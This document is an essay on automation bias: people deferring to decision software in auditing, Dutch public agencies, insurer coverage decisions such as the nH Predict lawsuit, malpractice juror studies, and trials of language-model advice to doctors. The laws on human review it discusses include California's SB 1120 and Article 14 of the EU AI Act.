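A 2011 experiment by Seow shows how a program's design can lead auditors to overlook problems. Novices assessed a company's internal controls, procedures to prevent errors and fraud, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. One version of the program made them record whether each control on a list was present. The other displayed a similar list but let them write about strengths and weaknesses freely. People who used the first version were more likely to miss weaknesses that weren't on the list.

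These were omission errors, like those of the mammogram readers who missed cancers the software had not marked. The participants may have made them without thinking the program was especially clever, because completing a list can feel like completing the job. Sutton and colleagues report that audit firms increasingly use such restrictive programs and that novices prefer them. When a major firm introduced one, its junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because they could finish tasks easily. In interviews for a 2020 study, other junior auditors admitted they didn't really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks.

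Experts can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a program's advice without weighing it, as doctors do when they ignore drug alerts out of habit. In an experiment by Jensen's group, novices relied on a program for detecting lies much more than experts did, but both groups tended to ignore it when it contradicted them. Sutton and colleagues were surprised that the experts didn't look at the program's information about its methods, because it would have let them judge how well the program's reasoning matched their own.

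The evidence about lost skills comes mainly from case studies. In one company, a program took over a corporate tax-planning task, and when the company stopped using it a few years later, the employees who had done the task before no longer knew how. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) uses a case study in accounting to explain how this can happen. As workers rely more on automation, they and their organisation become complacent. The workers then pay less attention to what the system is doing, maintaining their own skills, and checking its output. Both they and their managers may fail to notice the decline. A case study can't show how common the problem is, but it raises the same worry as the colonoscopy study, that people who lose a skill can no longer check the program.

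### People who always agreed

Two Dutch experiments in the late 1990s examined why people accept an expert system's advice. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998) found that 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers, even though both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice came as if-then rules attributed to an expert system.

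In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave participants incorrect advice from an expert system. Thirty-six agreed with it every time, and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less when tested and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra interpreted this using the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people may be persuaded either by thinking about an argument or by a simple cue such as the reputation of whoever is making it. He concluded that the participants who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

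The participants' poor memory scores are good evidence that they hadn't studied it. The evidence that they trusted the system is weaker, because bored participants would also make little effort, remember little and agree with whatever was in front of them. Nor do the results show that half of all users are incapable of disagreeing with a computer. In an experiment with six cases, for example, if everybody had the same 90% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, about 53% would accept all six.

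### Whether having to answer for a decision helps

If people follow wrong advice because they make too little effort, an employer might protect their judgment by holding them accountable for the results. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea after their 1999 study of students on simulated flights.

A result in Skitka's report to NASA on the simulated flights complicates Dijkstra's explanation. The students estimated that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, below the actual 94%, yet 23% of them followed all six of its wrong instructions. Telling people that a program is fallible may therefore do little good, because they can know this and still not check its advice.

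In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance on a similar task. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

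The simulator study of airline pilots suggests that the same effect may be harder to produce in professionals. Pilots may already have felt so responsible for their flying that a researcher's request added little, whereas a student earning course credit has almost nothing at stake until somebody asks for an explanation.

These experiments can show that people are able to check more carefully when they have a reason to, but not that professional accountability provides the right reason. The students could check every instruction against gauges that were always correct, and they had to account for their performance soon afterwards. An auditor works with ambiguous documents, and a fraud she misses may come to light years later or never.

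The effect also depends on what a professional has to justify. Skitka's students had to justify how well they had done, but an auditor's manager may ask whether she followed the firm's procedure. If that procedure includes a program, her safest answer is that she accepted its result. A firm makes this worse if it demands a written reason for every override but none for agreement, and such a rule can become the kind of coercive policy for which Cass held its author responsible. It would be fairer to judge her on a sample of cases in which she agreed with the program as well as those in which she didn't. Reviewers would have to work out the right answers themselves, which takes time but is the only way to discover whether she is checking the program's results.

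### Officials with no decision to make

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis studied large Dutch agencies that handle matters such as student loans and traffic fines. Officials who dealt with the public had traditionally had some discretion in applying general rules to particular people. As the agencies automated their work, that discretion passed to the people who designed the systems, a change that didn't depend on anyone trusting a computer too much.

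| Kind of agency | What the official does | Who has most of the discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Deals with the person and decides the case | The official |
| Screen-level | Enters the facts into a program that guides the decision | The official and the program's designers |
| System-level | Answers questions and handles complaints, while software decides ordinary cases | The people who turn the law into software |

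A police officer who stops a speeding driver may let her off with a warning because she is taking a sick child to hospital. In an automated system, a camera measures the speed and a computer finds the car's owner, calculates the fine and prints the notice, so nobody considers why the driver was speeding unless she appeals.

Officials can defer to software only in the first two kinds of agency. An official at a screen may accept a wrong result because she is busy, inexperienced or afraid of her manager, and the experiments on automation bias are relevant to her. At a system-level agency, software may decide 100,000 cases without a single override, but that is not evidence about the psychology of the staff. Someone chose a closed-loop design that left them no decisions to make, so training them to be more sceptical would be pointless.

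Groothuis writes in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision Making by Government Agencies* that government agencies used computers mainly for administrative work, such as word processing, in the 1970s and 1980s, and introduced legal expert systems in the 1990s. Some of these systems worked with limited human involvement and some with none.

But institutions don't always give decisions to a program just because it works well. In the 1980s researchers developed Tessec, an expert system for deciding claims under the Dutch General Assistance Act, which provided basic welfare payments. Svensson recounts that several studies showed it could improve officials' decisions, but the municipalities responsible for the payments didn't adopt it, and its developers stopped work. This case is a counterexample to Friedman and Kahn's expectation that good performance would bring a program authority.

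There are good arguments for moving discretion from street-level officials to the designers of the software. Officials can be inconsistent or prejudiced, and an applicant may never find out that a different official would have paid her. Software treats the same facts the same way, and its designers can in principle be asked to defend the rules they wrote.

Designers have to settle questions that the law leaves open. Suppose a benefit is lower for people who live with a partner, but the law doesn't say how much time together counts as living with someone. Officials could look at each household, but a program needs a definition. A designer might choose four nights a week, and that choice would affect every claimant even though no parliament had voted on it. Bovens and Zouridis worried about this loss of democratic and legal control. Outsiders may also find the rules hard to examine. In *Responsible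 AI and Power*, a study of these "system-level" bureaucrats, Peters, Smit and Versendaal observe that software vendors claim to be transparent with little substance behind the claim.

Appeals help with individual mistakes but work poorly against a mistake in the software. In an article published by FEPS, a European policy foundation, a parent with legal training describes suing a city after an algorithm assigned one of the family's sons to a school. The parent points out that a family can't easily tell whether a decision is wrong when it may depend on another faulty decision five steps earlier. School places are also limited, so a successful appeal for one child can take a place from another without correcting the error that affected them both. The parent therefore asked the administrative court to rule on the legality of the code, so that the city would have to answer for every decision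 the code had produced.

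## Insurers' predictions and the rules on who must decide

Unlike the Dutch agencies that let software decide ordinary cases, American health insurers say that a program may estimate how much care a patient needs but a doctor must make any decision to refuse care. In a lawsuit over a program called nH Predict, patients and their families claim that the doctor's decision was a formality.

### What nH Predict estimates

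nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages such care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, acquired naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

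The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount for each person it covers. The insurer can therefore make more money by paying for less care. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reports that in traditional Medicare, the government's own plan, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost an average of about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home.

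In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of millions of earlier patients. This makes it a statistical predictor, like APACHE. In one document that the Senate subcommittee obtained, naviHealth projected that a patient admitted in June 2019 would need 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

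An accurate average can still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose ten similar patients need 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 23 and 27 days of care, an average of 16.6. If the insurer stops paying for each patient after 17 days, four of them lose between one and ten days of care that they need.

Medicare bases coverage of a stay in a skilled nursing facility on the individual patient's needs. It pays if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in such a facility. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but could not end coverage because of that prediction alone.

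The estimates might also become stricter over time. If the records include patients who went home because an insurer had stopped paying, the program will treat their shortened stays as normal.

### Evidence that staff had to follow the estimates

In November 2023 Ross and Herman reported that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimates. For an estimate of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average of a whole caseload, an employee could allow one patient extra days, but only if others left early. Their evidence of what managers demanded came from internal documents and former employees, and no court has tested it.

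The Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They found that UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its overall refusal rate barely changed. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%.

These figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became stricter, but weak evidence that nH Predict was the reason. They cover requests made in advance, mostly for admission, whereas a length-of-stay estimate matters most after admission. Humana, which had used naviHealth since 2017, refused only 6.3% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. Accounts also differ on when naviHealth took over this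 work for UnitedHealthcare. The company gives July 2019, but the Senate staff describe 2022 as the first full year.

A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth stated that a care coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the document was wrong if it implied that the program decided admissions.

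The staff also obtained minutes about a different program, which sorted requests into those that UnitedHealthcare could approve automatically and those that needed review. In early tests, cases took less time and refusals increased. According to the minutes, refusals increased because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the program made the decisions more accurate, but refusals would also have increased if reviewers had deferred to it. Only an independent check of the extra refusals could show which explanation was right.

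The subcommittee's staff cited STAT for the claim that UnitedHealthcare set targets tied to an algorithm, so the two investigations do not confirm each other on this point. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024) noted that the staff's report cited Ross and Herman's work at least ten times. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to the insurers in 2026 that the subcommittee had "documented ways" in which employees may have been pressured to follow machine recommendations. That claim is stronger than the report's own evidence, at least for UnitedHealthcare.

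In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), allege that the companies did not let employees depart from nH Predict's recommendations, and disciplined or dismissed those who did. They say the insurer cut off most of the named patients after about 8 to 19 days. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was among them, and they say he was cut off after about 19 days.

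They also allege that patients who appealed refusals of prior authorization won more than 80% of the time. This is weak evidence of how often refusals were wrong, because patients across Medicare Advantage appealed fewer than 10% of refusals in 2022. Suppose they appeal 10 refusals out of 100 and win 8. The other 90 may be mostly correct, because people with weak cases don't appeal, or many may be wrong, because old and ill people often give up. A federal inspector general avoided this problem by examining a sample of refusals from 2019, and found that 13% of the refused requests for prior authorization met Medicare's rules. That figure covers many insurers and kinds of care, and it does not show whether a program influenced the refusals.

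### The company's reply and the state of the case

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, says in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the procedure. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. Coordinators may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

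The plaintiffs filed the case on November 14, 2023. Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* that on February 13, 2025, a judge allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. He dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining dispute is largely about the company's own documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

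The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) requires the companies to hand over records of how they evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this care. They must also produce documents on the program's goals and on whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code or data. The magistrate judge did not decide whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage, because that argument belongs to a later stage of the case.

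On September 1, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the companies to amend their defence (court minute, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). They want to argue that customers cannot claim they overpaid for insurance at rates filed with a regulator. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), this matters because one way the plaintiffs measure their loss is by how much less the policies were worth if a program replaced the promised review.

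Elkins also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert evidence. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had given them until the end of 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and had set the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September she asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. As of that hearing, no court had found that the program replaced a doctor's judgment.

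### Following a program without trusting it

If the allegations are true, naviHealth's employees followed a program's output for a different reason than the radiologists and students in the experiments did. A coordinator might be sure that the estimate was wrong for her patient but refer the case for refusal anyway, because her manager was checking the number of days against a target. Teaching her about automation bias would not help, because she would already have noticed the error, and her manager would have to change the target instead.

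The company's rule that only doctors can refuse care protects patients less if the doctors are under the same pressure. There are about 16 coordinators for every medical director, and a director reviews only the cases sent to her. If she works mainly from a coordinator's notes and has to meet a similar target, she has the formal power to disagree but little information to go on and a good reason to agree. Whether naviHealth's doctors worked under such conditions is still unknown. The records of pay and discipline should be better evidence than either side's description of the program.

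An insurer can pressure its reviewers without any program. Senate staff describe training sessions in 2021 at which Humana taught reviewers that long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the most seriously ill patients, were a "high-cost intervention". Between 2020 and 2022, its refusal rate for these hospitals rose by 54%. But Humana had relaxed its requirements during the pandemic, and the 2022 rate was only 7% higher than in 2019.

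A program adds a specific numerical estimate for each patient, which makes it easy to count how often an employee departs from it. Officials had published the pandemic triage protocols, but a patient whose coverage ends on day 17 may not know that an estimate exists.

### Laws that require a human decision

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied to state-regulated health plans and insurers since January 1, 2025. It bars algorithms from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

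Under the act, the programs also may not base a determination solely on data about a group or "supplant" a health care provider's decision-making, and state regulators can inspect them. The first rule is aimed at the kind of mistake in the example of the ten patients.

SB 1120 therefore requires more than a signature, but the rest is much harder to check, because a reviewer who reads the file carefully and one who opens it for a minute and accepts the estimate may leave identical records. The act sets no minimum time for a review and does not expressly forbid targets tied to a program's predictions. A regulator could argue that a 1% target supplants the professional's judgment, but would need the company's internal documents to prove it. The arrangement UnitedHealth describes appears to satisfy the rule about who may refuse care. The act probably would not cover the Lokken patients even if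 they lived in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead regulates how companies design "high-risk" AI systems. These include programs that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare benefits, and programs that assess risk and set prices for health insurance. Developers must make it possible for people to oversee these systems effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

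These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions about benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Under the original Act, those products include many medical devices.

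Article 14 names the psychological problem, which is unusual for a law, but it does not require anyone to measure it. A developer could add a warning about over-reliance and a button for rejecting the output, and an employer could train its staff to use both. Skitka's and Lyell's experiments give little reason to expect that to be enough, because the students in them also knew that the advice could be wrong, and many still followed it. The requirement of authority in Article 26 is more relevant to the allegations about naviHealth, because an employee who risks dismissal for rejecting an estimate does not really have the authority to reject it.

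Europe's data protection law already includes a stricter test. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* cites official guidance that this right covers decisions about access to health services. Under the guidance, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, and the person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. An organisation therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve the program's recommendations.

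To apply such a test, a regulator needs evidence of how much the program influences people. CVS told the Senate staff that its human reviewers could see its programs' recommendations but had no instructions to read them, which leaves open whether they did. An insurer could hide the estimate from a random half of its reviewers and compare the two groups' decisions. If refusals cluster around the predicted day only among reviewers who can see the estimate, the estimate is influencing them. Reviewing a sample of those refusals would then show whether the influence was harmful. Neither SB 1120 nor Article 14 requires such a trial.

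### How jurors judge doctors who reject advice

The Lokken plaintiffs are suing companies over a contract, but a treating doctor may have to defend her own decision in a malpractice case. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a junior emergency doctor whose guidelines tell her to use an AI system. The system recommends a treatment that turns out to be dangerous for her patient. Under the usual standard, she is negligent if a specialist would have made the right decision, even though overruling the system might feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

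In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that the law encouraged doctors to provide standard care whatever an AI system recommended, because departing from it on the system's advice could expose them to liability if the patient was harmed. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how ordinary people would judge such cases in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). About 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a case in which a patient was harmed. The AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

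Doctors who accepted the system's advice to provide standard care were judged more favourably than those who rejected it. If the system recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice and providing standard care gave doctors no similar protection. Doctors worried about being sued therefore had a clear reason to follow advice to provide standard care, but less reason than the legal scholars expected to reject advice to provide unusual care.

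Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues studied missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had failed to spot a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the problem than if the AI had also missed it or the radiologist had not used AI. A radiologist whose AI had also missed the problem fared little better than one who had not used AI. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

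An invented example shows how this could lead a doctor to follow advice she thinks is wrong. She believes the program's advice has a 60% chance of harming her patient and her own plan has a 40% chance. Suppose a jury would blame her for 25% of harms after she followed the program and 50% of harms after she rejected it. Her risk of blame is then 15% if she follows the program (25% of 60%) and 20% if she follows her own plan (50% of 40%), so she lowers her risk by choosing the option she thinks is more likely to harm her patient.

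The cautious response to an AI alert is to order another scan, even if the radiologist is fairly sure the alert is false. Bernstein and colleagues tested only missed disease, so their results do not show how jurors would treat a radiologist whose patient was harmed by an unnecessary biopsy. In both experiments, participants read short written cases and answered alone. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and a witness who explained that the system often raised false alarms might persuade them that rejecting its advice was reasonable.

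## Language models as advisers to doctors

The mock jurors read about AI systems that did one job, such as finding a brain bleed on a scan. A large language model can advise a doctor on almost any medical question. ChatGPT is the best-known example. These models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. A doctor can describe a patient in ordinary sentences, and the model produces a diagnosis, reasons for it and a list of tests to order.

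### Reasons without rules

The inconvenience that put most doctors off the early diagnostic programs has largely gone. A doctor can paste her notes into a language model, without the hour or more of translating and waiting that INTERNIST-1 required. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, doctors spent about 11 minutes on each case, including the time spent writing their own answers.

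Language models also lack the rules that a doctor could inspect in an expert system. A doctor who typed WHY into MYCIN saw the rule behind the program's question. A doctor can ask a language model why, but the reply is just more generated text. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact and leave out the information that led to it. A model can also give different diagnoses to doctors who enter the same case, as Everett's group found.

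Mistakes can be hard to spot because they may be small details in otherwise sensible prose. In one of Everett's cases, the model's analysis stated that the patient had a fever, although the temperature in the notes was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. A doctor objected, and the model's next reply corrected the mistake. She could catch it only because the model's output included reasons rather than just a diagnosis.

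Fluent explanations might make doctors more deferential, because a well-argued mistake is persuasive, but they might also make the mistake easier to spot. Researchers could test this by giving three groups of doctors the same wrong diagnosis, either as a bare answer, with a fluent explanation, or with the same explanation in clumsy prose. They could then count how many doctors in each group abandoned a correct judgment.

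Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Umerenkov's group in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which such explanations produced "particularly strong deference" among doctors who saw them before forming their own view. Both results suggest that explanations affect doctors' judgment, but they don't separate the effect of good prose from the effect of being given any reasons at all. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the studies it reviewed did not test fluency.

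### Planted errors and trained doctors

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial ran from June 20 to August 15, 2025, with 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

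Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. A random half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify.

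Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered the trial as *Trust or Verify?* and set out the scoring in advance. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which doctors had received the errors.

| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
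|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the groups' reasoning scores on those cases differed by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the errors was probably larger. This is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have learned about its dangers and are free to ignore it.

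As in Dratsch's experiment with radiologists, no group worked without advice, so the scores don't show how much harm the wrong advice did. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everybody took it. Both groups read text from the same model, so the trial can't show whether fluency was to blame, though NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap".

### Right answers given up for wrong ones

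The doctors in Pakistan did not record a judgment before they could see the advice. A study published in August 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, added that step. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a program called CORA that supports its answers with passages from a collection of dermatology guidelines and a textbook. CORA searches these texts up to three times, stopping early if it judges that it has found enough. It then passes the ten best passages to a language model, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

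The test with doctors used Llama 4 Scout, a language model that Meta had released in April 2025. The researchers wanted a model that a clinic could run on its own computers so that patients' data could stay on site.

Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The wrong advice consisted of the model's own mistakes, not planted errors, and the invitations had not mentioned that any advice would be wrong.

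The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of the 46 improved and only one got worse. Across 736 decisions, doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is nearly five to one, compared with about two to one in the trial of QMR and ILIAD, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

Chanda and colleagues measured reliance with two rates. The first is how often doctors switched to CORA's answer when they had been wrong and CORA was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they had been right and CORA was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

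| | Doctor thought a passage supported CORA's answer | Doctor thought no passage did | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Kept her own correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Doctors gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they had started out right and CORA's advice was wrong. These negative consultations were 35% of those 48 cases but only about 2% of all decisions. Chanda and colleagues call the overall pattern "discriminating" because doctors did not accept all of CORA's advice. They reserve the term "automation bias" for indiscriminate deference, in which doctors would hardly ever resist wrong advice.

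The trial in Pakistan used "automation bias" much more broadly, to mean the fall in average scores, and did not track whether individual doctors had adopted specific errors. A group of doctors who gave up a third of their correct answers could therefore appear badly biased in that trial but reasonably selective about the advice they followed in Chanda's. The two rates are more informative because they separate doctors who were misled from those who would have been wrong anyway.

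The most worrying figure in the table is the 35% of correct answers that doctors kept when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. It comes from only 23 decisions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. It is also unclear whether the apparent support persuaded doctors, because they rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have been readier to see support for it. The researchers asked them to rate the passages regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct, but people may not be able to do that. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies the passages and the correctness of the answer separately.

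By subtraction, six of the 23 switches from right to wrong happened when CORA's answer was also right, so bad advice did not cause those six. As in the trial of QMR and ILIAD, no group reconsidered the questions without a program.

The study also shows that doctors can defer to a language model even when it writes no fluent prose. Llama 4 Scout produced only the letter of its chosen answer, and everything else the doctors read came from guidelines and a textbook, yet they gave up correct judgments. Fluency may still make deference worse.

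### Lower trust without rejection

Choudhury and colleagues measured trust in advice and acceptance of it in an online pilot study in August and September 2025. A survey company recruited the 68 participants, 59 nurses and nine doctors. Each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation, and the advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. The researchers prepared the material with GPT-4, a model from March 2023, and a doctor checked it.

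Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and about 84% of the correct ones, so they weren't guessing. Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, they also trusted those modestly less, by 0.77 points on a scale from 1 to 7. For a typical nurse and an easier case, the researchers' model estimates a trust score of about 4.8 for a correct recommendation and 4.0, the middle of the scale, for a wrong one. Many participants may have felt slightly uneasy about a wrong recommendation, but not enough to reject it.

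The study is weak evidence about deference, because participants never gave a diagnosis of their own. A nurse who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not have had a correct one in mind, and diagnosing patients is not usually her job. Nobody checked the participants' professional credentials. Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted the 50 decisions that ran out of time as rejections. Without those decisions, the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations was 52%, so counting them as rejections hardly changed the main result.

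Participants also learned after every case whether the advice had been right, and they gained or lost points accordingly. In a clinic, a doctor may wait weeks to find out that a diagnosis was wrong, if she ever does. People who kept accepting wrong advice despite immediate feedback would probably not do better without that feedback. However, no hospital would keep using a program that was wrong more than half the time.

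### Whether judging first helps

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the model's at least has something to compare it with. Everett and colleagues tested both orders between December 2024 and January 2025. They gave 70 American doctors an hour each to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the doctor's. Twenty-seven doctors saw the model's analysis first, and the other 43 wrote their own answers first and could then revise them.

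Doctors scored 75% before they used the model, 82% when it gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first opinion. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the study was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

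That result doesn't settle whether doctors should judge first, because the model alone scored 87% on average, and when an adviser is better than the person it advises, encouraging deference will tend to raise the average score. Whether judging first protects doctors depends on how they do when the advice is wrong. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice and did not report separately on cases where it was wrong. After seeing the model's analysis, doctors who had judged first scored lower than before on the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, about 8%, and higher in 52. In 11 of the 12 cases, they lost only one point out of four.

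Columbia DBMI's account more directly supports making a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, since people in the experiment it describes deferred more when they saw the recommendation first. Chanda's study shows that this protection is limited. All of its doctors judged first, but when they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their correct answer about a third of the time.

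Everett's trial also revealed a problem with showing the model a doctor's answers. Doctors who judged first had to paste their answers into the model along with the case. The model was instructed to ignore them, but its list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis could therefore get it back from the model and take this as confirmation. She can avoid this by writing her diagnosis down but not showing it to the model until it has produced its own.

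Almost all the doctors in both groups agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. This is only partly reassuring, because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among readers of heart tracings.

### From written cases to real patients

In a written case, somebody else has already questioned and examined the patient. A doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask, and a wrong suggestion early on might stop her from asking the question that would have exposed the error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested doctors in conditions closer to those of a clinic. They received suggestions from a voice-based program while they were still gathering information, and the researchers saw signs of overreliance. The consultations were simulated, so no patient's treatment depended on them.

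epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in Science in which OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, outperformed doctors on a range of difficult tasks, including cases from a real emergency department. This performance is a reason to consult such a model, but it doesn't show what doctors would do with its mistakes.

A hospital could measure deference in a working clinic by asking doctors to enter a provisional diagnosis, showing them the model's answer for a random half of patients, and having specialists establish the correct diagnosis later.

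### Losing the skill to disagree

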